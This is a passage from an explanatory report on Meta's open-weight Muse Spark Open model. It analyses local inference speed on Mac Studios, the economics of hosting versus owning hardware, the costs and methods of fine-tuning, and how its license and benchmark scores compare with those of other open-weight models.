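Apple's results are 25% of the theoretical maximum speed with two machines and 18% with four. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is usually the main limit on how fast a model generates text. For each new token, the machines must read 42 billion active parameters, which take up about 23.6 GB at 4.5 bits each. Each M5 Ultra reads 1.2 TB per second, so two machines reading at the same time could generate at most about 102 tokens per second, and four about 203.

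Part of the gap may come from the shared parameters. If Apple kept them at 16 bits, the machines have to read about 48 GB for each token, and the limits fall to roughly 50 tokens per second for two Macs and 100 for four. The two Macs then reached half of their limit and the four a bit over a third. The rest of the time probably goes to exchanges between the machines and other fixed delays, which adding machines doesn't shorten. That would explain why doubling the number of Macs falls so far short of doubling the speed.

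Reading a prompt, unlike writing an answer, is limited mainly by calculation speed, because the machine can process many prompt tokens together and read each weight once for all of them. The software developer Willison describes how the company EXO used this difference by having an Nvidia DGX Spark read the prompt and an older Mac Studio, with an M3 Ultra chip, write the answer. The Nvidia machine could do about four times as many calculations per second, but the Mac had three times the memory bandwidth.

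The M5 Ultra processes prompts much faster than the M3 Ultra. In Apple's tests on smaller models, it produced the first token up to 4.6 times sooner and generated text 1.6 times as fast. Spreading Muse Spark Open over more Macs also speeds up the processing of long prompts by a factor of up to 1.8, according to *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* (Voorhees, 2026).

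### What the tests leave open

Apple had the machines generate 128 tokens per test. At 25 tokens per second that takes about five seconds, which is too short to show whether the Macs slow down as they heat up or whether the link between them fails. An agent fixing a difficult bug can easily work for an hour or more.

The context was also short for a coding agent, which adds every file it opens and every error message to its context and can fill 8,192 tokens within a few steps. Apple also tests at 65,536 tokens, only a sixteenth of the model's full context window. Generation slows down as the context grows because the machines have to read more keys and values for each new token. The amount of slowdown depends on details of the design.

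By a rough calculation, two M5 Ultra Macs would take at least six minutes to read a big project of a million tokens for an agent's user. The M3 Ultra can do about 26 trillion calculations per second by EXO's figures, and multiplying by Apple's factor of 4.6 gives about 120 trillion for the M5 Ultra. Reading one token takes about two calculations per active parameter, or 84 billion in total, so two Macs could read at most 2,800 tokens per second. The real wait would be longer because the work of relating tokens to each other grows faster than the prompt does.

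Apple points out that 36 tokens per second is faster than people read. This matters in a chat but less for an agent, because people don't read most of what an agent writes. If an agent takes 200 steps and writes 500 tokens in each, two Macs need 67 minutes just to generate the text.

Independent tests could settle much of this, but buyers have only just begun to receive the machines. Miller (2026) reported in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* that orders placed in late October were due to arrive between late November and early December. In mid-November, the Korean Apple site KMUG still relied on Apple's own figures in *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026).

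RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) reports one user's measurements of a smaller model from the Qwen family on an M5 Ultra. With 128,000 tokens of context, the Mac processed the prompt in roughly half a minute, at about 4,100 tokens per second, and then generated 96.5 tokens per second. The model ran on one machine and used 156 GB of memory, less than a third of what Muse Spark Open needs, so the result shows that the chip can handle long contexts but not how fast Meta's model would run.

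### What the Macs cost

Miller reports that a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory and 1 TB of storage costs $22,299, so a pair costs $44,598 before tax. That storage is enough for the 4-bit version. Anyone who wants to compress the original 16-bit weights themselves needs a bigger drive, because those files take up 1.6 TB.

Most of the price is for memory. Upgrading from 96 GB to 512 GB adds $15,500. According to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, that is about 3.9 times the 2025 price per gigabyte for the same upgrade. Geerling's previous-generation 512 GB machines cost $11,699 each.

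Four 256 GB Macs may be a better buy than the recommended pair of 512 GB ones. Two 256 GB models cost less than one 512 GB model, as Pandey noted in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* (2026), so four provide the same total memory as the pair for slightly less money. Apple's tests also suggest that four machines generate text 47% faster. However, Apple sells the 512 GB option only with its best version of the M5 Ultra, so the cheaper machines may have fewer GPU cores, which would make them process prompts more slowly. The buyer would also have to connect and maintain four computers.

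Electricity adds little to the running cost. Apple measured a peak of about 300 watts for one M5 Ultra Mac running models other than Muse Spark Open. Two machines drawing that much power all day would use 14.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs $2.88 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### What hosts and Meta charge

The five hosts in *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* all charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens the day after the release. Four of them also listed cached input at $0.15 per million tokens. This discount matters a lot for agents because they send the model the whole conversation at each step, and the host can reuse its earlier work on everything except the newest part.

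Meta doesn't list Muse Spark Open on its own API but sells the closely related Muse Spark 1.3. The venture capitalist Tunguz reports that the standard tier of Muse Spark 1.3 matches the hosts' prices and that the data-sharing contributor tier costs $0.10 and $0.20. Meta's stronger model, Muse Wonder, costs $4 and $20, according to MapleHill Labs' *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

The cost of a whole task is easier to relate to actual work than the price per token. Aleinikov (2026), in *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*, reports that Muse Spark Open cost an average of $0.84 per task in tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, compared with about $2 for the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. For the price of two Macs, a developer could have a host run about 53,000 such tasks, or 145 a day for a year.

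### When two Macs pay for themselves

At 25 tokens per second, two Macs generate 2.16 million tokens in 24 hours. A host would charge $9.18 for that output. After paying for electricity, the owner saves $6.30 a day, so recovering the Macs' purchase price takes more than 19 years.

This leaves out input, which the host also charges for. Tunguz assumes that agents read 30 tokens for every token they write. If 90% of the input is cached, each million output tokens comes with 27 million cached and 3 million new input tokens, and the hosted price is

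27 × $0.15 + 3 × $1.25 + $4.25 = $12.05

The Macs also need time to read the new input. If they read 1,000 tokens per second, about a third of the maximum estimated above, they would still write 2 million tokens a day. That makes the break-even times much shorter, at least for an agent that runs continuously.

| Use of the two Macs | Hosted price of the same work | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|
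| Output only, day and night | $9 a day | 19 years |
| One agent with its input, day and night | $24 a day | Almost 6 years |
| The same agent, 2,000 hours a year | About $2,000 a year | 25 years |

Even the middle case is generous to the Macs, because it assumes that they maintain their speed in long contexts and that hosts don't lower their prices. The Macs could hardly ever break even on output against Meta's contributor tier, because Meta would charge 43 cents for a day's output from Muse Spark 1.3, which is less than the Macs' electricity costs.

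If the owner could sell both machines for half their price after three years, their cost would fall to about $23 a day including electricity, and the agent that works day and night would roughly break even. But high memory prices are a large part of why these Macs are expensive, so if memory prices fell, the Macs could lose much of their resale value.

For a company that uses the model heavily, speed becomes a problem before price does. Tunguz calculates that 100 million tokens a day would cost $49,157 a year on Meta's standard tier, with all input at full price. Two Macs cost slightly less. But at 30 input tokens per output token, the company needs 3.2 million output tokens a day, and a pair of Macs that handles one request at a time can't produce that many.

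### Why GPU servers are cheaper with many users

Hosts can charge so little because they serve many customers at once. A server generating text for one person reads 23.6 GB of weights for each token. If it processes several requests together, it can read an expert once and use it for every token that needs it.

The saving is smaller at first in a mixture of experts than in an ordinary model, because different tokens need different experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a batch of n tokens uses a share of the experts equal to 1 − (31/32)ⁿ. Using the estimate of 799 billion parameters in the experts, and 4.5 bits throughout, gives these figures:

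| Requests at once | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 GB | 23.6 GB |
| 8 | 110 GB | 13.8 GB |
| 32 | 296 GB | 9.3 GB |
| 128 | 451 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 512 | 459 GB | 0.9 GB |

With 128 requests, the server already reads nearly the whole model at each step, so extra requests add almost nothing to the weights it has to read. Eventually the limit becomes either computation or the memory needed to store every request's keys and values.

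Tests on other models show the same pattern. In *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development*, Raschka found that a DGX Spark was faster than an H100 GPU costing six times as much when each handled one prompt at a time, but the H100 was clearly faster with 128 at a time. For Meta's small Muse Glimmer model, LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports up to 236 tokens per second for one user on a gaming GPU and up to 1,452 in total across users.

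The cost of a rented server depends on the same effect. Rents vary with the chip, the provider and the length of the contract, so take $4 per GPU per hour as an assumption. Eight GPUs then cost $32 an hour, or $768 a day. The cost per million output tokens is

hourly rent ÷ (0.0036 × tokens per second)

One user who got 100 tokens per second from this server would pay $89 per million tokens, about 20 times the hosted price of $4.25. To match that price, the server would have to produce about 2,100 tokens per second all day, the output of around 50 agents each generating 40 tokens per second without a break.

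A busy host can do much better than that. A B300 GPU reads about 8 TB per second from memory, so eight of them could in theory generate about 18,000 tokens per second in total for 128 users. Two Macs reached a quarter of their simplest theoretical limit. If the server did the same, output would cost about $2 per million tokens at the assumed rent. The host could use the difference between its price and this cost to pay for staff, idle hours and whatever it owes Meta under the revenue limit. A company with a few hundred programmers might reach similar costs during the day, but it would also pay for the server at night and on weekends unless it could rent by the hour.

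Renting by the hour suits short projects especially well. At the assumed rate, a university group would pay $320 to run the model for a ten-hour experiment and would have no hardware to resell afterwards.

Mac owners can also run several requests at once. Judging by Apple's figures, about 30 of the 40 milliseconds per token on two Macs are spent on something other than reading 23.6 GB of weights. If those 30 milliseconds stayed the same with eight agents, the pair would generate roughly 100 tokens per second in total. With the mix of input and output used above, it would then pay for itself in about a year and a half. This is the best realistic case for buying, but it requires eight agents with useful work to do around the clock. It is also the least certain estimate here, since nobody has published a test of eight long tasks running at once on two Macs.

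### Reasons to run a private copy anyway

Some organizations have reasons to pay more. A law firm, for example, may have promised a client that its documents will never leave the firm's own computers. The firm then couldn't use a hosted service, even one that promises not to store or train on the documents, because the host would still receive them. It couldn't use a rented GPU server either, because the server is in someone else's data center. A rented server may be enough for a company that only wants to be the sole user of the machine.

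Other users need a model that doesn't change or disappear. A medical research group might have to repeat an analysis in five years with exactly the same weights, but a host can drop a model once too few customers use it. A research ship with a poor satellite connection can't rely on a host.

Scientists who study how models work often need to see or alter the numbers inside the network while it runs, which ordinary APIs don't allow. Developers who have changed the weights may also struggle to find a host for their version, and they may have to pay for a whole server, whereas a host can spread the cost of the standard model over thousands of customers.

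Many of these users don't need a model this large. LMSYS reports that Muse Glimmer, which Meta released under Apache 2.0, runs on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. It is weaker, but it may be good enough for a law firm that mainly wants to search and summarize its files.

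## What it takes to fine-tune or otherwise adapt the model

Anyone who can use Muse Spark Open can adapt it with better instructions and tools at little extra cost. Changing how the model behaves without them takes training. One server with eight large GPUs, at the $32 an hour assumed earlier, is enough to train a small add-on. Training all 816 billion parameters with everything in GPU memory takes at least 164 GPUs of 80 GB each. Moving part of the data to the servers' ordinary memory cuts that to about 48 but slows training. Meta supplied software for both kinds of training but didn't mention the data or methods used to create the model in its announcement.

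### Prompts and tools

Suppose a games studio has its own scripting language, which was not in the model's training data. The studio could put a 50,000-token manual in every prompt, which would add less than a cent per request at the hosts' price for cached input. It could also give the model a tool that runs each script and returns the error messages, so that the model can fix its mistakes.

This works through any host, and the studio can take its manual to a better model when one comes out. But the model may keep following the patterns of more common languages, however good the manual is. If it does, training is worth considering. Either way, the studio will need a set of test tasks to tell whether training helped.

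### Low-rank adapters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices alongside them. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the adapted layer replaces its weight matrix W with

W′ = W + B · A

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67 million numbers. B could then have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. The numbers in B all start at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training begins.

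Stanford's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) reports that developers usually attach adapters to the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other, and that adapter files are often a few hundred megabytes. An adapter of 200 million numbers would take 400 MB, and training it would need about 3 GB of memory beyond what the model uses.

The original weights take up most of the memory, because every training example has to pass through them. Eight B300 GPUs can hold the 16-bit version and have about 670 GB left for activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps to work out how each trained number should change.

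A variant of LoRA called QLoRA stores the fixed weights in 4 bits. For Meta's small Muse Glimmer model, Unsloth reports that QLoRA works with 24 GB of memory, while ordinary LoRA needs more than 40 GB. Scaling the 24 GB up by parameter count gives about 650 GB for Muse Spark Open, slightly more than eight H100s have. This estimate is crude, but it suggests renting eight H200s instead. NVIDIA's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta’s Muse Spark Open* (2026) notes that Meta also published its own 4-bit version. That version is meant for running the model, so a developer should check that their training software accepts it.

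### Training all the weights

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's numbers so that each next token of an example answer becomes more likely. A developer can do this with an adapter or with the full set of weights. Full training needs far more memory because Adam, a common optimizer (the algorithm that decides how much to change each number), keeps several records per parameter:

- the weight itself, at 16 bits: 2 bytes
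- its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would improve the answer: 2 bytes
- a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight: 4 bytes
- a running average of past gradients: 4 bytes
- a running average of their squares: 4 bytes

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 13.06 TB for 816 billion parameters, not counting activations. An Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, has 21 TB of memory, according to Together AI, so one rack would be enough. Renting it would cost $288 an hour at the assumed rate.

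A team with fewer GPUs can move some of these records into the servers' ordinary memory. *TorchTitan Backend*, from the documentation of the reinforcement learning library verl, lists this option for fitting larger models. If only the weights and gradients stayed on the GPUs, they would take up about 3.3 TB, which fits on 48 H100s. Training would be slower because the software would have to move data between the two kinds of memory.

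The computation for training costs little. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token, so 100 million tokens (10,000 examples of 5,000 tokens, used twice) take 2.5 × 10¹⁹ calculations. An H100 can in theory do roughly 10¹⁵ per second. At a fifth of that speed, 200 of them would finish in about ten minutes, for $140. Loading the model and getting the software to work would take much longer. The studio needs the large cluster for its memory and would use its speed only briefly.

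Fine-tuning also requires people who can operate a GPU cluster. Together AI warns that a single hardware fault can wipe out hours of progress. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says that before hosted services existed, a company that wanted to do this kind of training had to hire an infrastructure team, find GPUs and debug failed runs. Both companies sell hosted training, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, but few software companies have staff who have trained a model across dozens of GPUs.

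### What the mixture of experts adds

Because each token passes through only one expert in 32, an average expert gets about 3 million of 100 million training tokens, and one that the router rarely picks may get almost none. A small data set can therefore change some experts a lot and leave others unchanged. Training can also cause the router to send too many tokens to a few experts, leaving the GPUs that hold the others idle.

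An adapter on the attention layers avoids much of this, but it doesn't change the experts, which hold about 98% of the parameters by the estimate above. Adapters on the experts can change more, but they require 256 sets of small matrices per layer.

The experts are also too large for one GPU, so each GPU stores some of them. A token's data may have to travel to eight GPUs and back in every layer that has experts, which makes the network between servers important. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how a team trained a mixture of experts with about a trillion parameters from scratch on shared public machines. People had thought this unfeasible, partly because of slow connections. Training from scratch is a much bigger job than fine-tuning, so teams outside the largest AI companies can evidently manage a model of this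 size if they have access to a supercomputer.

### Reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning needs good answers to copy. Reinforcement learning only needs a way to score the model's own attempts, which suits programming, because the studio can run a script and see whether it works. LMSYS (2026) describes a loop with three steps:

1. The model attempts each task several times, in a separate environment that carries out its actions and returns a reward.
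2. The trainer adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely.
3. The software copies the new weights to the machines that generate the next attempts.

In GRPO, a widely used method, the trainer compares attempts at the same task. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 attempts fix a bug and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The two successes score +1.73 and the six failures −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so training needs hard tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

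The hardware has to hold the model for training and usually a second copy for generating attempts at the tasks. *TorchTitan Update* (Simpson, 2026) presents tests by Meta's PyTorch team in which reinforcement learning ran on 40 GB300 GPUs for coding tasks and 20 for terminal tasks. The team trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Two of those GPUs could just about hold its full training state, so most of the hardware must have gone into speed, long contexts and generating attempts. Muse Spark Open has 14 times as many active parameters, so a similar run would need hundreds of GPUs or much more time.

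Mixture of experts causes a further problem. One program often generates the attempts and another trains on them, and tiny rounding differences between the two can make the router pick different experts for the same token. The trainer then corrects a slightly different model from the one that generated the attempts. PyTorch's *Miles* (2026) lists a feature for aligning generation and training as one of the framework's main parts. Meta's TitanRL uses the same model code for both and, in some configurations, makes their probabilities exactly equal.

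### Hosted fine-tuning

A company can also pay someone else to run the training. Thinking Machines Lab sells LoRA training by the token through its Tinker service, but Muse Spark Open wasn't on its price list in the second half of October. The prices for other large models in its *Models & Pricing* give an idea of what training Muse Spark Open might cost.

| Model | Total and active parameters | Longest context | Price per million tokens | 100 million tokens |
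|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 billion, 41 billion | 64K | $5.61 | $561 |
| Inkling | 975 billion, 41 billion | 256K | $11.23 | $1,123 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion, 40 billion | 256K | $14.58 | $1,458 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | 256K | $32.00 | $3,200 |

Inkling is the closest match in active parameters, so $500 to $1,500 is a fair guess for a modest fine-tuning job on Muse Spark Open. Reinforcement learning would cost far more. A run of 500 steps, each with 64 tasks, 8 attempts per task and 20,000 tokens per attempt, produces 5.1 billion tokens. At Inkling's shorter-context prices, generating and training on them would cost about $53,000, not including the cost of processing prompts and tool results.

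Together AI and Fireworks AI, two of Meta's launch hosts, are the obvious places to ask about fine-tuning. Together AI offers the model through its API and sells supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with adapters or full weights. But its *Together Post-Training* gives Qwen, GLM and Kimi as examples of models it can train, not Muse Spark Open. Fireworks AI has a similar range of services. The revenue limit may delay such offers, because a large company that tunes the model and then serves it to customers probably needs Meta's agreement.

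Running a fine-tuned model can cost more than training it, because a fully fine-tuned model needs its own server, at $768 a day. Fireworks AI can serve many customers' adapters on one shared copy of a model, so a small customer doesn't have to pay for a whole server. This is a strong reason for the games studio to prefer an adapter, if a host offers the service for this model.

### Distillation into a smaller model

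The studio may not need a model with 816 billion parameters for one scripting language. It could train a small model on the large one's outputs instead, as Meta did when it distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark.

If a start-up has Muse Spark Open solve 100,000 programming problems at 5,000 tokens per solution, the 500 million output tokens cost $2,125 at the price that Doubleword and the launch hosts charge. Training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the solutions through Tinker would add about $2,050. For a little over $4,000, the start-up would get a model that runs on one good graphics card, if the license allows this use of the outputs.

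A team that runs the weights itself can also record the probability that the large model gives to every possible next token and train the small model to match these probabilities, which carry more information than the finished text. APIs rarely return all of them. The small model will still be weaker outside the tasks it was trained on, so distillation suits a narrow, repetitive job better than open-ended software work.

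### What Meta supplied and what it kept

TorchTitan has supported Muse Spark Open since release day, and its supervised fine-tuning can use conversations with several turns, according to PyTorch. The software can split the work across GPUs by training examples, by layers, within layers, by stretches of a long text and by experts. It can also read weights in Hugging Face's format. Using it saves an outside team months of engineering. But the published reinforcement learning tests used the much smaller Qwen model, so the first team to try reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open will probably run into unexpected problems.

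Meta's announcement doesn't mention training data, training code or settings, a base model, or intermediate checkpoints. Fine-tuning doesn't require any of these, but each would allow something that the finished weights alone don't.

With the training data, researchers could check whether it contained test questions, which would inflate the model's scores. Developers could also mix some of the original data into their own, a standard way to keep a model from losing old skills while it learns new ones. Without the data, nobody outside Meta can retrain the model with certain material left out.

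The missing settings also make it harder to choose an optimizer. A developer might want to replace Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer that needs about 12 bytes of memory per parameter because it keeps one running average instead of two. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports that switching from Adam to Muon for fine-tuning makes results worse because it disrupts what the model has already learned, though LoRA reduced the damage. A team that doesn't know which optimizer Meta used would have to choose one by trial and error, which costs $288 an hour if it trains all the weights.

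A base model is a model after its first long training on raw data, before post-training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse requests. Thinking Machines Lab recommends base models for research on post-training and for teams that want to do all of their own post-training. Meta has a base model, which Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.3 share, but outsiders have to start from the finished model, with its existing behaviors and added safety training, and train against whatever they don't want. Checkpoints from partway through training would let scientists see when a skill or an unwanted behavior first appeared.

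### Adaptations published so far

Most of the known adaptations are compressed copies. On the day of the release, Meta published its 4-bit version and Unsloth published its own set of compressed files. Unsloth's page is tagged "imatrix", a method that runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most and stores those more accurately. Compressing a model this way takes much less hardware than training it.

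No organization appears to have announced a fine-tuned version by early December 2026. Seven weeks is a short time to fine-tune a model this size, and companies that tune a model on their own code have little reason to publish the result. The cost probably also keeps many hobbyists away. They can instead train Muse Glimmer on a single 24 GB graphics card, and its Apache 2.0 license has fewer conditions.

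## How the terms compare with those of other open-weight models

A company can run Muse Spark Open or any of its main Chinese rivals for its own use without paying the model's maker. The licenses differ mostly in their terms for very large companies, makers of coding tools and companies that host the model for others. Meta's terms for hosts are close to those of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and much stricter than those of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that also beats Muse Spark Open at coding.

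### Meta's own earlier licenses

Meta's license for Llama 3.2 has a limit based on users, not revenue. A company needs Meta's permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release. Meta released the model on 25 September 2024, so only the figures for August 2024 count. Meta can refuse for any reason, and a company it refuses has no right to use the model, even for research.

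A company with 600 million users that August could later grow to 2 billion and keep its rights, so the test excluded only a short, fixed list of very large companies. Muse Spark Open has a revenue limit instead, which a much smaller company can pass as it grows. A host with 500 business customers can outgrow the free terms in a year, while a messaging company with 800 million users can probably put the model in its app without asking Meta.

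Llama 3.2 also required a "Built with Llama" label, which could go on a website, in the product or just in the documentation. Developers could use Llama's outputs to train another model, but if they released that model, its name had to begin with "Llama".

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids many uses, including military and nuclear work, operating heavy machinery, and removing safety measures. Like the Llama 3.2 license, it withholds the multimodal models from licensees in the European Union, but not from end users. For example, a German software company couldn't build on these models, but its staff could use an American product that contained them.

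Muse Glimmer, Meta's small model, has none of these restrictions because it is licensed under Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to sell, host or modify it. A host with $30 million in revenue can therefore offer Muse Glimmer without negotiating with Meta. Anyone who passes on copies has to include the license and keep the existing notices.

### Kimi K3, the closest match

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, almost three months before Meta released Muse Spark Open. The license in Moonshot's *Kimi-K3* requires companies that run a "Model as a Service" business and have more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement. Meta may have taken the figure from Moonshot, but the two licenses could differ in their details.

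Moonshot's text answers several questions that Riley's summary of the Muse license leaves open:

- Revenue includes that of all affiliates, over any 12 months in a row.
- A marketplace that only relays requests to other hosts is exempt.
- So is a product for end users that has the model built into particular features, such as an accounting program that explains errors.

Under the Kimi license, a host above the limit needs the agreement before it uses the model for "any commercial purpose", and the definition of a host isn't limited to companies that host Kimi. A cloud company above the limit that hosts only other models would apparently need Moonshot's consent to put Kimi K3 in a shopping app. Purely internal use remains free.

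Kimi K3's naming rule is milder than Meta's. Only products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue have to display "Kimi K3", while Riley mentions no minimum size for Meta's label. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, traces the rule to Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025 under a lightly modified MIT license. The standard MIT license is short and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. The agreement for hosts was new with K3.

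Willison also found seven providers offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter at its release, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Muse Spark Open's hosts likewise matched Meta's price for Muse Spark 1.3. This repeated pattern makes it somewhat more likely that such agreements keep prices up, though hosts could have copied the maker's price in both cases.

### GLM 5.3, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, set its limit for GLM 5.3 at $10 billion, 500 times Moonshot's. A host above the limit must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. This clause applies to Amazon, Microsoft and Google but not to specialist hosts the size of Together AI. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the rest of the license follows the MIT license almost word for word.

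Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, object that the GLM license doesn't define "affiliates", although the Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines. A small host partly owned by a $10 billion company can't easily tell whether it needs the review.

Alibaba's Qwen models come under at least three licenses. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 is under Apache 2.0. For the largest, Qwen3.8-Max, eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) cites reports of a $50 million revenue limit that applies to hosts and to makers of an "AI work assistant". Qwen's published license for a third model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, defines such an assistant as an independent product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office work. That license restricts these products at any level of revenue, so even a one-person start-up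 needs Alibaba's permission to sell a coding assistant built on the model.

This is an important difference from Meta's terms because makers of coding assistants are among the most likely customers for Muse Spark Open. Going by Riley's summary, Meta asks them only for a label, as long as their product doesn't count as a hosted service.

According to Brand and Lambert, DeepSeek released V3 under a custom license but switched to the looser MIT license with R1, and many other Chinese companies followed in 2025. Forkast reports that DeepSeek V4-Flash also uses the MIT license. DeepSeek has since released V4.1 Flash, which may have different terms.

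The table compares the licenses for which enough detail is public. "Hosts" means companies that sell access to a model, as each license defines it.

| Model | Who needs the maker's consent | Duty to show the name | Banned lawful uses | Training on outputs | Regional limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | Hosts above $20 million | Products built on it | Military and critical infrastructure | None reported | None reported |
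| Llama 3.2 | Companies with over 700 million users at release | Products that contain it | Yes, in a separate policy | Allowed, with "Llama" in the new model's name | No multimodal models for EU licensees |
| Muse Glimmer | Nobody | None | None | No limit | None |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts above $20 million | Very large products only | None | No limit | None |
| GLM 5.3 | Hosts above $10 billion | None | None | No limit | None |
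| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | All hosts and makers of AI work assistants | Very large products only | None | No limit | None |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Nobody | None | None | No limit | None |

If the Muse license did restrict training on outputs, it would be at odds with Zuckerberg's views. In the August essay that Constellation Research quotes, he defended distillation and wrote that "you can learn from anything you can observe." But a start-up can't rely on that statement of principle in place of the license.

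The limits also affect quite different companies. This table shows whether each one would need the maker's consent for commercial use:

| Company | Llama 3.2 | Muse Spark Open | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host with $30 million in revenue | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maker of a coding app with $60 million in revenue | No | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes |
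| Messaging company with 800 million users that hosts no models | Yes | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Cloud company with $50 billion in revenue and 100 million users | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Small models get the looser licenses

Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai have each released a small model under a standard license and a larger one under their own terms. Z.ai's smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, has an unmodified MIT license. Using a standard license for a small model makes commercial sense, since the model attracts developers and its maker loses few sales.

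In September, Brand and Lambert saw Western companies loosening their licenses while the leading Chinese ones tightened theirs. Google and Meta had both moved to Apache 2.0. A month later, Meta departed from that pattern by placing a limit much like Moonshot's on Muse Spark Open, which competes with Meta's own API.

A model's size, age and quality probably affect its downloads more than its license does. Forkast argues that custom licenses reduce downloads, citing 4.65 million for DeepSeek V4-Flash against 2.78 million for Kimi K3, which has a custom license. The argument is weak, because the Kimi K3 files take up 1.56 TB and few people have the hardware to run them. GLM-5.3-Flash had only 441,000 downloads despite its MIT license, although it was also newer.

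### Mistral Large 4, Ergo and Nemotron

Buyers who rule out Chinese models have several Western alternatives, but they can't assume that the terms are looser.

The French company Mistral has changed its terms from model to model. Mistral (2025) released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for another model, gave no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The furniture chain with $2 billion in revenue could not have used that model even internally. IntuitionLabs describes another Mistral license, the MNPL, which prohibits anyone, regardless of size, from supplying the model commercially without a separate agreement.

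*Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral planned a custom license for Large 4. The company published the weights in late October. Given this history, a large company should read the license before testing the model.

Amazon released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model, on 1 December, also under its own license. In *Amazon Ergo*, Cornelißen (2026) considers the license more generous than its name suggests but not open source. Amazon's cloud business sells access to AI models, so anyone hosting Ergo in particular has reason to check for conditions that protect that business.

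Nvidia, which makes Nemotron 3 Ultra, has a standard contract for models called the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement. It applies this contract even to the copy of Muse Glimmer on its service, although the base model is under Apache 2.0. Anyone who gets a model from Nvidia may therefore need to check which terms apply to that copy.

### How the models compare in ability

At launch, Muse Spark Open was competitive but not the strongest open-weight model. In Meta's own table, it scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, behind GLM 5.3 (45), Kimi K3 (44) and Qwen3.8 (40). It beat all three on JobBench and MCP-Atlas.

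Qwen reported a score of 53.4 for Qwen3.8-Max on JobBench, below the 61.8 that Meta reported for Muse Spark Open. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen reported 86.6, about ten points above Muse Spark Open's score. Each company tested its own model with its own setup, so small differences mean little.

Meta's model does worse in newer results. The table's figures for DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and AutomationBench-AA, a test of agent work, come from Amazon (2026). Those for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents in a terminal, come from Mistral.

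| Model | Maker's country | DeepSWE | AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 77.9 | 73.3 | – |
| Ergo | US | 74.2 | 70.0 | – |
| GLM 5.3 | China | 69.5 | 62.2 | 40 |
| Inkling 2 Small | US | 67.3 | 45.6 | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 59.1 | 57.8 | 41 |
| Muse Spark Open | US | 56.6 | 49.7 | 6 |
| Beam | US | 42.0 | 48.5 | 3 |

Amazon ran DeepSWE itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The other two columns are harder to dismiss, because the AutomationBench-AA scores come from an independent leaderboard and Terminal-Bench 4.0 is part of an index by Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 21 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The gap between it and Muse Spark Open was much smaller on version 2.1, an easier test, where Kimi K3 led by less than nine points.

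Muse Spark Open's score on AutomationBench-AA also weakens the case for using it as an agent. It trails GLM 5.3 by more than 12 points on that benchmark, though it leads on JobBench and MCP-Atlas. A buyer who wants an agent to handle invoices, for example, would learn more from testing both models on 50 real invoices than from any of these scores.

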